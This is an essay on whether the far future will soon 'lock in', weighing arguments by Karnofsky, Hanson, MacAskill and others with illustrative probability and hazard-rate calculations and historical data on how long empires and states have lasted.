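# Can we predict that the long future will soon lock in? What an argument for it would need

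## What is being claimed when someone says the long future will soon lock in?

"Lock-in", in writing about the far future, is an event after which far fewer outcomes remain likely for some important feature of the world, such as who rules it or what its rulers value. Some philosophers, economists and writers on AI think such an event could come this century, and that its effects could last as long as civilisation does, possibly billions of years.

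The claim reached a general audience in July 2021 through Cold Takes, the blog of Holden Karnofsky, who at the time helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky argued in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* that people could develop the means this century to spread rapidly through an empty galaxy, and that the century could therefore determine the galaxy's whole future for tens of billions of years. Whoever ran the expansion might be able to decide what sort of people would govern the settlements and what values those societies would hold, and those choices might last for many billions of years. Karnofsky said only that there was a chance of this "value lock-in", without estimating how likely it was.

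The roadmap to Cold Takes' series *The Most Important Century* splits the claim into two parts and gives them "a good chance". First, technology developed this century produces a world in which humans as we know them no longer drive events. Second, whatever does drive events, perhaps minds that run as software and perhaps AI with aims of its own, builds highly stable civilisations across the galaxy. Only the second part involves lock-in, and "a good chance" of it has to mean less than one in two, because Karnofsky's opening post lists ways in which nobody from Earth ever settles the galaxy, from engineering limits to extinction, and puts their combined probability above 50%.

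### Digital people and AGI

Karnofsky (2021), in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, described a digital person as a computer simulation of a particular human being that lives in a virtual environment and reacts to it as the original would. Engineers might make one by copying the workings of a human brain. Like other software, a digital person could run faster or slower than a human, would not have to age, and could be copied exactly, as many times as there were computers to run the copies. Much of this description comes from *The Age of Em*, by the economist Robin Hanson, who calls these minds "ems".

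In Karnofsky's example of lock-in, a community of digital people forms its own government, which turns authoritarian and repeals its citizens' rights. To stay in power forever, the ruler obtains the source code of the virtual environment, or sends robots to alter the server, and reprograms the environment so that certain facts can never change. If someone is about to replace the ruler, or a new religion is about to become dominant, the software blocks the action or returns the whole environment, including the people in it, to an earlier state. The same method could permanently keep dictators out or protect basic rights, though Karnofsky found the idea disturbing.

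Control from inside the server is plausible in this example, but an outside enemy could still hack the machine or blow it up. The example relies on distance to prevent this, since after a long period of settlement the server might be light-years from anyone who wanted to try. Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, carried a critique of the claim, which Karnofsky described in *Weak point in "most important century"* as a point about competition between societies. They could go on attacking one another however complete each government's control at home. Karnofsky admitted that his own discussion had been "pretty hand-wavy" and said he was far from confident in it. He added that most of his case for the century's importance would survive without lock-in, because the century would still be the last chance to shape the handover from humans to something else.

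Later writers rely less on digital people and more on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The fullest treatment is *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. It assumes AI good enough that somebody could build a system to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. That is roughly human-level ability, and the argument does not need superintelligence. AGI matters to the argument because it could do all the work that keeps an institution going, whereas every government so far has had to act through officials and soldiers with wishes of their own. *AGI and Lock-in* does not claim that very stable institutions become possible as soon as AGI arrives, since designing AI with the right stabilising traits could take longer.

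### What counts as lock-in

Karnofsky uses "lock-in" to mean that key facts about a society, such as who holds power or which ideology dominates, stay in place indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years. He calls the opposite "dynamism", in which such facts change over decades, centuries or millennia. *What is lock-in*, a survey of definitions from a group called Formation Research, defines lock-in similarly, as a feature of the world staying stable for a long time. Taken literally, that definition covers the Pyramids of Giza, which the survey accepts, so a claim of lock-in also needs to specify which features matter.

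In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) sorts the catastrophes that could cost humanity its potential by what they lock in: a world without people, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form. He defines lock-in as key aspects of the future becoming "almost impossible to change".

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in in terms of probability rather than ability. On their definition, a feature locks in at a given moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and only a much smaller set of outcomes has more than a trivial probability afterwards.

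They take the probability to be that of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but cannot foresee things like the weather or the exact DNA of people not yet born. This separates the two parts of a claim like "I am 50% sure that this institution is very stable". The 50% measures the speaker's ignorance, and "very stable" describes the institution's real prospects. They worry most about *global value lock-in*, after which every powerful actor holds values from a much-reduced range and is very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. A lock-in that lasts millions of years but not forever still counts if it makes a substantial difference to how good the long-run future is.

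These definitions differ when applied to a civilisation ruled by a council of immortals with unchallenged power. The rulers can amend any law but never will, because they approve of the current laws and nothing will change their minds. In Karnofsky's sense, this society has locked in. In Ord's sense, the answer depends on whose options are considered, since the rulers could change everything by a vote but their subjects can change nothing. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reject Ord's wording because of this sort of difficulty. They point out that it is hard to say what options an agent has if someone created that agent to dislike certain changes. By their own test, the laws locked in once it became very likely that the council would keep them. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), counts rulers who could change course but won't among the central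 cases that the concept ought to cover.

Suppose that either the United States or China comes to dominate the world after the arrival of superintelligent AI, and that its form of government then keeps changing dramatically. Karnofsky's definition does not apply, because nothing stays fixed. But which country won may still matter in the long run, if American dominance tends to lead to better or worse futures than Chinese dominance does. MacAskill uses this case to argue that "lock-in" is an awkward term, and he prefers "persistent path-dependence". An effect counts as persistent path-dependence if it could easily not have happened, lasts in expectation for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and changes how good one should expect the far future to be. He says that lock-in as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define it is basically a large amount of persistent path-dependence, with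 no sharp threshold where it starts.

A drawback of the broad definitions is that they group very different outcomes together. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that theirs does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze somebody's current best guess from the settled view of a thoughtful society that remains open to persuasion but has run out of reasons to change. They also count human extinction as lock-in, along with independent colonists spreading so far apart that nobody can ever coordinate them all again, which many people would call the opposite of lock-in. It is therefore much easier to argue that *some* lock-in is coming than to argue that it will be the permanent tyranny the word brings to mind.

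### Five views of the long future

Not everyone thinks that there is anything left to lock in. *AGI and Lock-in* opens with five views of what will happen to intelligent life over the next millions or trillions of years:

- A: Humanity will almost certainly die out within a million years.
- B: Darwinian pressure will spread life through the stars and rapidly push it towards maximal reproduction.
- C: Moral reflection will reliably lead intelligent beings to one particular higher goal, such as the happiness of all creatures.
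- D: The future is uncertain at root, and at no point will anyone be able to predict the next thousand years of choices.
- E: People could stabilise many features of society for millions or trillions of years, but in many different shapes, so a great deal depends on what happens early.

On views A, B and C, the long future is already predictable, at least in outline. Someone who holds one of them can forecast extinction, a galaxy of breeders or a galaxy of the enlightened without waiting for any event this century to decide it. On view D, no event ever settles the future. View E is the only one on which the future is open now but could be settled later, and it is the view Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman defend.

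They defend it with an important qualification. Even if many stable shapes are possible, history might still tend strongly towards one of them. They think view D unlikely, but they allow that one could reasonably argue that extinction, Darwinian expansion or moral convergence is the probable end-point.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), another Forethought paper, considers an argument for moral convergence based on wealth. People's selfish desires tend to run out as they get richer, but their desire to do good does not, so in a rich enough future even a weak moral preference would determine how most resources are used. The paper's objection is that the desires that never run out may be selfish, such as the desire to live as long as possible, or moral but mistaken, such as the desire to build endless temples to a favoured god. An immortal dictator could also learn what is good and not care.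 These objections seem enough to show that convergence isn't inevitable, but they leave open whether it is likely. The paper's argument against Darwinian expansion is that future people will understand evolutionary forces and could coordinate to stop them. This argument is weaker, because whether anyone will be able to coordinate on that scale is a large part of the dispute.

Hanson thinks that writers on lock-in don't distinguish view B from view E. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 response to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he describes two different ways in which values might stop changing. An immortal power might take over the world and forbid any departure from its wishes, or decentralised competition might continue until the fittest values had become the most common. Who wins matters enormously if one power takes over, but much less if competition selects the values.

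Karnofsky allows for both and describes three possible futures. In one, governments fix whatever they choose. In another, military competition fills the galaxy with hard-working, aggressive beings that nobody chose but that someone might have predicted. In the third, "true dynamism" survives, perhaps because somebody took steps to protect it. He argues that if events this century determine which future we get, this is the most important century, even if that future is the dynamic one. He may be right, but his argument is about how much is at stake, and it would hold even if no ruler or creed ever became permanent.

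### Possible, likely, soon

Most of the detailed work concerns what is possible. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that, given AGI, people could use error correction to store a detailed statement of their values without losing any of it, and could build institutions that would very probably pursue those values faithfully. Such an institution could last for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers joined in founding it and gave it the means to defend itself. That is a demanding condition, and the three authors themselves allow that almost nobody might want an institution whose goal even its founders could not revise.

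They are especially confident that a society could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because one that did not mind stagnating could manage it. For a trillion years, setting aliens aside, they think stability is more likely than not to be possible, and they say the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%. These are probabilities that such a society *could* exist, and they don't measure the chance that anyone will build one.

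"Soon" is also ambiguous. When Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman write that the future could become determined "relatively soon", they mean relative to trillions of years. Karnofsky imagines an opponent who expects the settlement of the galaxy to take another 500 years, or even 100,000, and notes that this disagreement is smaller than a pixel on his chart of galactic history. But a difference of that size can decide whether a forecast about this century is right. If the chance of lock-in were 1 in 100,000 every year, the chance of lock-in would be about 0.1% within a century and above 99.99% within a million years.

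Claims about lock-in also differ in how much would be fixed. An institution can be stable against everything except the decisions of certain people. For example, a world might hold elections forever but let voters decide every policy. *Beyond Existential Risk* lists a permanent world government, the legal rights of digital beings and the division of resources in space as things that could lock in. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, adds irrevocable threats to retaliate against an attack, and the power to shape what future generations want. A permanent ban on one weapon would meet most of the definitions but leave nearly everything else open.

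MacAskill does offer an estimate that covers likelihood, timing and extent together. In his view the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or a takeover by AI. The arithmetic behind such a statement is standard. Let V be the value of the long-run future and H everything that happens up to 2100. Then

Var(V) = E[Var(V | H)] + Var(E[V | H]).

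The left side is today's uncertainty. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that an observer in 2100 would still face on average, which is about two-thirds of the total on MacAskill's estimate. The typical error of the best available forecast scales with the square root of the uncertainty, so it would shrink by only about 18%. MacAskill's estimate is a personal judgement with no model behind it. Even if it is right, the future would still be mostly open in 2100, although this century would matter a great deal.

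Someone can predict that the long future will settle without predicting what it will settle into. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is wildly unpredictable while it spins, although a bystander can be certain that the ball will end up in some slot. The definition in *AGI and Lock-in* builds in this distinction by requiring real uncertainty before the event. If the well-informed observer in that definition could already name the values that will win, those values would already be locked in.

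The difference matters most to people who want to influence the outcome. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, reserves "lock-in" for events that *predictably* affect the very long run. Extinction seemed to her a clear case, but she doubted most other candidates because the effects of human action so often fade within centuries or even years. She was unsure how far this would hold in a world with superintelligent AI. MacAskill replied that, by 2100, he thought the probability of some event that meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilisation was more than 50%, and the probability of one that prevents life from Earth ever spreading to the stars was under 1%. He gave a lower probability to an event whose effect on that value is predictable, at least in expectation, but he thought the difference was too small to change the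 comparison.

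## What would an argument for the claim have to show?

### The exchange between Hanson and Karnofsky

Hanson's *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?* (2021), a reply to Karnofsky's post on digital people, starts from the view that governments fall when people who together hold enough of the local military power coordinate a rebellion. A totalitarian government therefore tries to stop its subjects from finding out who else would join one. It controls schools and news, plants spies, and watches its own officials most closely of all. Because this takes a lot of resources, Hanson expects societies that do it to lose to outside competitors that don't.

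Hanson saw two situations in which a frozen society might survive anyway. One is a civilisation-wide government with no outside rival. The other is a local government whose territory costs so much less to defend than to attack that it needn't worry about its neighbours. This second situation depends on the offence-defence cost ratio, which is what an attacker must spend to take a place divided by what its holder must spend to keep it. Either government might be able to keep paying what Hanson called "crazy costs" to enforce its rule, and he said he did worry about such scenarios.

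Karnofsky answered in the comments that a society may be able to lock in some of its features with little sacrifice. Modern regimes have differed widely in ideology, respect for human rights and the well-being of their citizens without falling far behind one another economically or militarily. He thought such differences might become easier to maintain as civilisation nears technological maturity, when nearly all important technologies have been invented. He also thought that weaker versions of several factors could add up to "quite a lot" of lock-in. Defence might be just easy enough that rivals would rather settle empty space than attack each other. A few governments that share some norms might hold power, even if no single government rules. And the features might take fairly few resources to enforce.

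Hanson replied that if Karnofsky had no plausible scenario beyond a civilisation-wide government or very cheap local defence, then the claim that billions of years "will likely get locked in soon" needed an argument that one of the two was likely. The discussion of ems and resettable virtual worlds seemed to him irrelevant to that. Karnofsky said he didn't follow. He imagined that outside threats had gone, because of a world government, a few closely coordinating governments, or space settlements that are easy to defend against incoming probes. (Defending such settlements is a separate matter from the balance of attack and defence on Earth.) In that case, he said, he would worry much more about lock-in if people could build settlements that reset themselves than if they had only today's technology. He asked whether that seemed unreasonable, and the exchange ended there.

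Karnofsky was right that digital life is relevant. Leaving aside features that take little to maintain, the probability of lock-in is the probability that a society becomes safe from outsiders, multiplied by the probability that it then locks in. Hanson was asking about the first probability, while Karnofsky was talking about the second. Anything that raises the second raises the product, unless the first is zero. Hanson's main objection to resets was also that a society with competitors couldn't sustain them, and that objection goes away under either of his own two conditions. In the same post, he had even conceded that digital life affects the first probability. He expected most ems to live packed into a few cities, or even one, and thought this would make a world government "more feasible and likely".

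Hanson could still say that the effect on the second number is small. He doubted that AI below human level would catch people who plotted in indirect language. He also doubted that reading the surface of an em's mind would give a government much advantage over hearing and reading everything it said, and he thought the enforcers might themselves be lazy, corrupt or rebellious. But a government that can reset minds as well as read them doesn't have to catch a plot early. It can return every citizen to last year's state, as long as it notices the plot before it succeeds. Corrupt enforcers remain a problem, because somebody has to control the reset.

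Hanson had the stronger position on the demand itself. Karnofsky's comments describe how outside threats could disappear but don't argue that they probably will. In a later post on the weak points of his series, he went into more detail. He suggested that whoever first automates scientific research, even by a few months, could gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead and consolidate power on Earth. Alternatively, the major powers might divide up the galaxy by an agreement that they can perhaps enforce, or space settlements might prove easier to defend than to attack. The agreement adds a possibility to Hanson's list, since it would keep several governments safe from each other even where attack was easy. But Karnofsky offered all of these as reasons why military competition *might* end, and gave no probability for any of them.

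Hanson made the same complaint in his 2022 review of MacAskill's book for Overcoming Bias. He said MacAskill's argument needed some power to take over and impose its values everywhere. The only scenario he found remotely adequate was "foom", in which a single AI improves so quickly that it overwhelms everyone else. Hanson was sceptical of foom, and said MacAskill hadn't tried to show how any slower scenario could produce the same result.

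Hanson never dealt with features that have little effect on success in war and trade, though. His own example, the colour of the ems' virtual wallpaper, makes them sound trivial. Karnofsky's point was that such features can still matter enormously morally. Which of two equally capable dynasties rules a planet may matter a great deal to the people living there, even if it makes no difference to the planet's military strength. But the evidence is weak. Regimes of many kinds have coexisted for decades, which shows that different kinds can survive competition in the short run, but not that any one of them could keep its character for a million years. Some of the regimes Karnofsky had in mind have already gone.

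Karnofsky also suggests that weak factors can combine, but his comment doesn't say which combinations would be enough for lock-in. If any one of several factors would be enough on its own, each extra factor makes lock-in more likely. If lock-in needs a mild defensive advantage, a small number of rivals *and* cheap enforcement, each of these is easier to believe than Hanson's extreme versions, but all three have to hold at once. Three independent factors with a probability of 0.6 each hold together only about 22% of the time.

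### Four conditions

Suppose someone met Hanson's demand in full and proved that a civilisation-wide government was coming. They would still not have shown that the future will soon lock in, because the government might not want permanence, or might want it and fail. A complete argument has to establish four things:

- **Power.** Somebody soon gains enough control, over enough of civilisation, to fix the feature in question.
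- **Motive.** Whoever has this control wants to make the feature permanent, or at least never chooses to undo it.
- **Stability inside.** The arrangement survives rebellion, succession, accidents and value drift, which is unintended change in the aims that its rulers or institutions pursue.
- **Security outside.** No rival overturns it.

The words "enough of civilisation" matter most for the argument from easy defence. A permanent tyrant could lock in a single star system while the rest of the galaxy remained open. Karnofsky's original claim was about the whole galaxy's future, so this argument also has to show that most places lock in, or that some early event decides who gets them.

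Karnofsky's list of what has kept past societies changing fits these headings fairly well. Rulers die, one generation replaces another, governments can't monitor everything, and droughts or shortages upset their plans. These belong under stability inside. Elected governments also try to improve people's lives, so they don't usually aim to keep things as they are, which belongs under motive. He thought that technology could remove all these sources of change, but that it was much less likely to remove attack from outside.

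Some invented numbers show how the conditions interact. Say that a civilisation-wide government has a probability of 0.2, that sufficiently cheap defence has a probability of 0.3, that the two are independent, and that either would give security outside. The probability of getting at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.2)(1 − 0.3) = 0.44.

If power, motive and stability inside each have a probability of 0.5, the total is

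0.44 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.055,

or a little over one in twenty. These figures are purely illustrative, and nobody in the dispute has proposed them.

Changing the outside routes has surprisingly little effect on the total. If features that take few resources to maintain count as another independent route, with probability 0.3, security outside rises to about 0.61 and the total to about 0.076. Even if security outside were certain, the total would be only 0.125. Assuming that the two original routes are independent doesn't matter much either. They might well partly exclude each other, since easy defence makes it harder for anyone to conquer the world. If they never occurred together, the probability of at least one would be 0.5, and if a civilisation-wide government arose only where defence was also easy, it would be 0.3. The total would then be between 0.038 and 0.063.

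It matters whether the four conditions tend to occur together. Each probability in the chain should be the chance of that condition *given* the ones before it, and there are good reasons to think that power makes the others more likely. Taking over the whole world removes outside rivals, and someone who has seized power has usually shown some interest in keeping it. MacAskill's essay for Forethought adds that self-interest would be enough to make rulers who could live indefinitely want permanent power, even without an ideology. Staying in power would also help them protect whatever they valued. If power has a probability of 0.5 and each of the other conditions then has a probability of 0.8, the probability of all four is about 0.26, nearly five times the figure in the first example.

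MacAskill supports the motive condition with history, including the religious persecutions of Tudor England. Mary I ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, and a few years later her half-sister Elizabeth I outlawed it. This is good evidence that rulers try to entrench their beliefs, but the quick reversal counts, if anything, against internal stability. MacAskill answers that future technology would remove the causes of such reversals, such as the death of the ruler.

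Karnofsky's argument about motive is different and depends on an asymmetry. A society that has not chosen permanence keeps getting new chances to choose it, whereas one that chooses it for even a few years may be stuck with it indefinitely. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the chance of making that choice is 1% per decade. The chance that somebody has made it is about 63% after 1,000 years, but only about 8% after 80 years. So the asymmetry supports eventual lock-in much better than it supports lock-in soon, unless, as Karnofsky suggests, digital people running at high speed go through a great deal of history in the rest of this century. The argument also works only if the choice is irreversible, which the conditions about stability and security test, and a society could instead use its chance to forbid permanence.

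For the whole claim to be more likely than not, the product of the four probabilities must exceed one half. If they are equal, each must exceed about 0.84, the fourth root of 0.5. If they are unequal, their average must be higher still. If any one of them is 0.5, the product cannot exceed one half, even if the other three are 1.

Splitting a forecast into enough steps can make it look improbable, which is a reason to use conditional probabilities and count every alternative route. But the method can still give a high answer, since four conditions at 0.95 each give a total of about 0.81. Someone who thinks lock-in is likely should be able to say which conditions they put that high, and why.

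### How low the yearly risk has to be

Putting 0.5 on "stability inside" hides how much the phrase demands when the period is billions of years. A useful way to see this is through the hazard rate, the chance per year that an arrangement ends, given that it has lasted so far. An arrangement with a small hazard rate *h* survives one year with probability 1 − *h*, and *T* years with probability (1 − *h*) multiplied by itself *T* times. If *h* never changes, this is very nearly

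S(T) = exp(−hT).

For an even chance of lasting a billion years, S(T) must equal one half, so the rate is *h* = ln 2 / *T* = 0.693 / 1,000,000,000, or about 7 in 10 billion per year.

| Hazard rate per year | Time by which half of such arrangements have ended | Chance of lasting a million years | Chance of lasting a billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 years | effectively zero | effectively zero |
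| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 years | effectively zero | effectively zero |
| 1 in a million | 690,000 years | 37% | effectively zero |
| 1 in a billion | 690 million years | 99.9% | 37% |
| 7 in 10 billion | 1 billion years | 99.9% | 50% |

For the tens of billions of years that Karnofsky mentioned, the rate would have to be at least ten times lower again.

In a note in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney applies the same calculation to Martin Rees's estimate that humanity has an even chance of surviving the next century, which gives a risk of about 6.9 in 1,000 per year. An even chance of lasting a billion years requires an annual risk ten million times smaller.

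Hazard rates from independent causes add up, so the combined rate for rebellion, drift, attack and accident must stay within 7 in 10 billion per year. A government with perfect control at home but a 1 in 100 million chance of a fatal attack each year would have a chance of exp(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, of lasting a billion years. Even perfect internal stability is therefore not enough to establish the claim.

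The hazard rate may not be constant. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, assumes a constant rate partly for simplicity and partly to avoid making things too easy for people who think that we can shape the far future. Many people expect the danger to civilisation to fall once it has spread through space, which Tarsney calls plausible but highly speculative. Settling other planets clearly protects against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but offers limited protection, if any, against engineered diseases or hostile AI. Hardly anyone a century ago could have imagined the risks that most worry us now. Writers who expect lock-in usually assume that the hazard rate will fall. For civilisation to have at least an even chance of survival, the yearly rates must then add up to no more than 0.69.

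Hanson thinks the danger could also rise. He wrote in 2022 that even a power that dominated civilisation on Earth for a very long time would face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. If he is right, a low hazard rate before then would be little evidence of a low rate afterwards, and the longest versions of the claim would need a separate argument about aliens.

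The table can also mislead in the sceptic's favour, because nobody knows the hazard rate of a government that doesn't yet exist. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that the rate will be practically zero and a 90% chance that it will be 1 in 10,000. Your average estimate of the rate is then 9 in 100,000, which seems to rule out lasting a billion years. But the chance of lasting that long is about 10%, because that is the chance that the rate is practically zero. To argue for an even chance, a claimant therefore needs roughly 50% confidence that the arrangement belongs to an extraordinarily stable kind. That is still a lot to ask, but it doesn't require an average estimate below 7 in 10 billion.

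### Who has to prove what

Hanson and Karnofsky disagreed partly because they were discussing claims of different strength. Hanson's post described Karnofsky as seeing "a substantial chance" of permanent totalitarian rule. In his later comment, Hanson changed this to the claim that lock-in is likely and coming soon, which was more than Karnofsky had said.

To argue that lock-in is possible, someone has to describe an arrangement that could work and answer the known objections to it. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, attempts this. Once someone has done this reasonably well, anyone who says lock-in is *impossible* has to show that every route to it is blocked. Hanson doesn't attempt to show this, and he accepts that totalitarian regimes might be able to last under either of his two conditions.

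"Worth acting on" is harder to show because it depends on more than probability. Tarsney lists four things that determine the value of trying to make a lasting difference to the world. The better state has to be significantly better, we have to be able to make it more likely, it has to last once we have it, and the worse state has to last if we fail. The last requirement is easy to forget, but if a dictatorship would have collapsed within 300 years anyway, preventing it makes a difference for at most 300 years, even if the free society we get instead lasts much longer.

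His model therefore uses exp(−rt) for the probability that nothing has cancelled the difference by time *t*, where *r* is the combined annual rate of events that would destroy the good state and events that would have brought it about anyway. The example compares spending $1 million on reducing the risk of human extinction with spending it on public health in poor countries. It assumes that civilisation eventually spreads through space at a steady speed, so the number of stars within reach grows with the cube of time. With generally cautious figures for the other inputs, spending on extinction risk has the higher expected value if *r* is below about 0.000135 per year. At that rate, half of the differences are cancelled within about 5,100 years.

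That threshold is nearly 200,000 times higher than the hazard rate needed for an even chance of lasting a billion years. Tarsney's example is about extinction, but he says the model could also describe efforts to improve political institutions or moral values. If so, work on lock-in could be worth funding even if the results would probably last no more than a few thousand years. But Tarsney's $1 million changes the chance of survival by only 2 in 100 trillion, and he warns that the case for such projects may depend on letting tiny probabilities of enormous benefits decide what we do. People who reject that kind of reasoning will want a better chance of success before they act.

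Karnofsky and MacAskill both make claims of this middle strength. Karnofsky calls lock-in "a serious enough possibility" to raise the stakes of the century, and MacAskill isn't confident that the events he describes will happen but thinks they are likely enough to justify work on them. Hanson worries about the same scenarios, so he might agree about the danger, but he disagrees about what to do. MacAskill wants institutions strong enough to limit competition between values while people reflect, and Hanson thinks those institutions could themselves become the permanent central power that everyone fears. Anyone who says lock-in is worth acting on has to answer this objection, because a high probability of lock-in doesn't justify funding a project that might increase it.

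As Hanson said, the burden of proof falls on whoever claims that lock-in is likely and soon. Karnofsky came closest to giving a chain of estimates, in *Forecasting transformative AI* in August 2021. He put the chance of AI that transforms the world this century at about two-thirds. If that happened, he saw at least a 50% chance that humans as we know them would soon stop being the main force in events. If that happened too, he saw at least a 50% chance that whatever replaced them "will be able to create" a stable galaxy-wide civilisation. Multiplying two-thirds by 50% and 50% gives one in six. Someone impressed by AI progress since 2021 might raise the first figure to 1, which would increase the product only to one in four.

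The final step in the chain is also about the ability to achieve lock-in. Karnofsky says elsewhere that a government with this ability wouldn't necessarily use it. If half of those with the ability used it, the chance of lock-in would fall from one in six to one in twelve. Two of his figures are minimums, so the probability implied by his actual beliefs could be higher, but nothing in the chain makes lock-in more likely than not.

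A sceptic might say that the starting probability is too low for any such argument to succeed. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, it will span tens of millions of centuries, and any given century has less than a 1 in 10 million chance of being the most important. Karnofsky replied that such a civilisation must be near its beginning now, and that early centuries are better candidates than later ones. If you expect a stable galaxy-wide civilisation to begin within the next 100,000 years, an average century in that period has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one in which it begins. He admitted that this probability was still about 100 times lower than his own estimates.

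The lower the starting probability, the stronger the evidence has to be. To get from 1 in 1,000 to an even chance, the evidence has to be about 1,000 times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false, and starting from 1 in 10 million, it has to be about 10 million times more probable. Karnofsky thinks much of the evidence is visible before looking at the details of AI. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all of earlier history, and programmable computers are less than a century old. These facts make it more plausible that somebody will soon gain extraordinary power. They are much weaker evidence that anyone would then want to lock in the future or succeed in doing so, and unusually rapid change is not an obvious sign that change is about to stop.

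MacAskill explicitly argues that persistent path-dependence is likely to occur soon. This is a broader notion than permanent rule by one government or one set of values, because it can occur without a ruler who wants permanence or institutions that keep their aims for a billion years. Anyone who cites his argument in support of permanent rule still has to supply evidence for both the ruler and the institutions.

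## Does the short life of past states count against it?

To have an even chance of lasting a billion years, a government would need a yearly risk of ending roughly one five-millionth that of historical empires. Anyone who expects a permanent government therefore has to explain why the future would differ so much from the past.

### How long states and empires have lasted

Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, analysed 168 empires dating back to the third millennium BCE. Their mean lifetime was 298 years, and the median was 210. The lifetimes closely fit an exponential curve, which is what a constant hazard rate produces. If the rate is constant, an empire that has stood for 500 years has the same chance of falling next year as a new one, about 1 in 300. Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, had already found this pattern in a smaller sample, which according to Ciliberti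 contained 41 empires from before 600 CE, with a typical lifetime of about 220 years.

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, got a different result for young states. They applied survival analysis, a method for studying death rates, to hundreds of premodern states, and found that the risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after foundation and then levelled off. Luke Kemp, one of the team, wrote in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025) that the trend appeared in both databases they used, one with 324 states and the other with 291, and remained when they left out dynasties, which tend to be short-lived. None of these studies found that states become safer as they get older.

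When a state ends is partly a matter of convention. In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, Kemp (2024) cautions that an "end" can mean total collapse, a coup that installed a new dynasty, or Rome's change from republic to empire. Ciliberti's database treats Rome and Byzantium as one long-lived state but counts every Chinese dynasty separately. Kemp also left out 30 political units because their dates or their status as states were too doubtful, including Elam and Venice, two of the longest-lived entries in Ciliberti's list.

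Choices like these could change the average by a factor of several, but not by a factor of five million. If states end at a constant rate of 1 in 298 per year, the chance that one lasts a billion years is exp(−1,000,000,000/298), or one in a number with about 1.5 million digits.

A more generous method treats long survival as evidence of durability. *Theories and Models*, a chapter on predicting societal collapse, discusses this idea and a similar argument by the astrophysicist J. R. Gott. Gott reasoned that we probably aren't seeing a thing at a special moment in its life, so the chance that it will last at least another *Y* times its present age is 1/(1 + *Y*). For a 2,000-year-old institution, another billion years is 500,000 times its age, which gives a chance of about 2 in a million. The findings of Scheffer and colleagues also count against using this rule for states, since a state's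 risk of ending didn't fall with age.

### What survived in the exceptions

Ciliberti lists five empires that lasted more than a thousand years. Elam, in what is now Iran, and the Pandyan dynasty of southern India each lasted about 2,000 years, and the others were Rome, Byzantium and Venice. Luck alone could explain why these five lasted so long. If all 168 empires had faced the same constant 1 in 298 risk of ending each year, about six would have passed a thousand years, since 168 × exp(−1,000/298) is about 5.9.

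Long survival may also require a lot of change. The University of Exeter's announcement of the study by Scheffer and colleagues mentions societies that came through crises and lasted much longer, but "had to reinvent themselves in the process". A state that survives this way hasn't locked in much besides its own existence.

How long something lasts depends heavily on which feature one measures. Haywood's *Here today, gone tomorrow* describes joint research on the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE. Reigns ended at a constant hazard rate of about 7% per year, which gives a half-life of ten years, but the office itself lasted more than 2,100 years. Someone in 200 BCE who predicted that an emperor would rule China in 1800 would have been right, but could not have guessed which family the emperor would come from.

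The Catholic Church has lasted nearly 2,000 years. It still has a bishop of Rome, and its congregations still recite a creed that bishops drew up in the fourth century. Some of its teaching has not lasted as long. In 1864 Pope Pius IX condemned the view that everyone is free to choose a religion by the light of reason, but in 1965 the Second Vatican Council declared religious freedom a right. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make a related point about the Bible in *AGI and Lock-in*. The text has survived, but its writers didn't record enough of their views for anyone to work out what they would have thought about moral problems that new technology has created.

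A form of government can also outlast individual governments. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) studied the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010, and report that about half of all regime changes replaced one autocracy with another. This weakens the sceptic's inference a little, because something important may persist through many short-lived states. But it would have to persist without any one government protecting it, which is not how most accounts of lock-in work.

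### What caused the changes

*AGI and Lock-in* gives four reasons why past governments failed to last: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of people, new technology, and rebellion. It discusses natural disasters separately. Karnofsky lists mostly the same causes. We need to ask what would have to happen for each cause to stop.

Foreign intervention ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century. Foreign pressure can also force change without an invasion. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853, and its government then rearmed. A government that ruled the whole world would have no foreigners to fear, but it could still fail from within. In *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, a computer simulation of farming societies, growing neighbours annexed 70% of the states,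 and the other 30%, including all of the largest empires, collapsed from within. The largest empires had few rivals capable of conquering them, but their populations grew until there were not enough elite positions. An automated government might not have this problem, but the result suggests that a lack of rivals may not be enough for stability.

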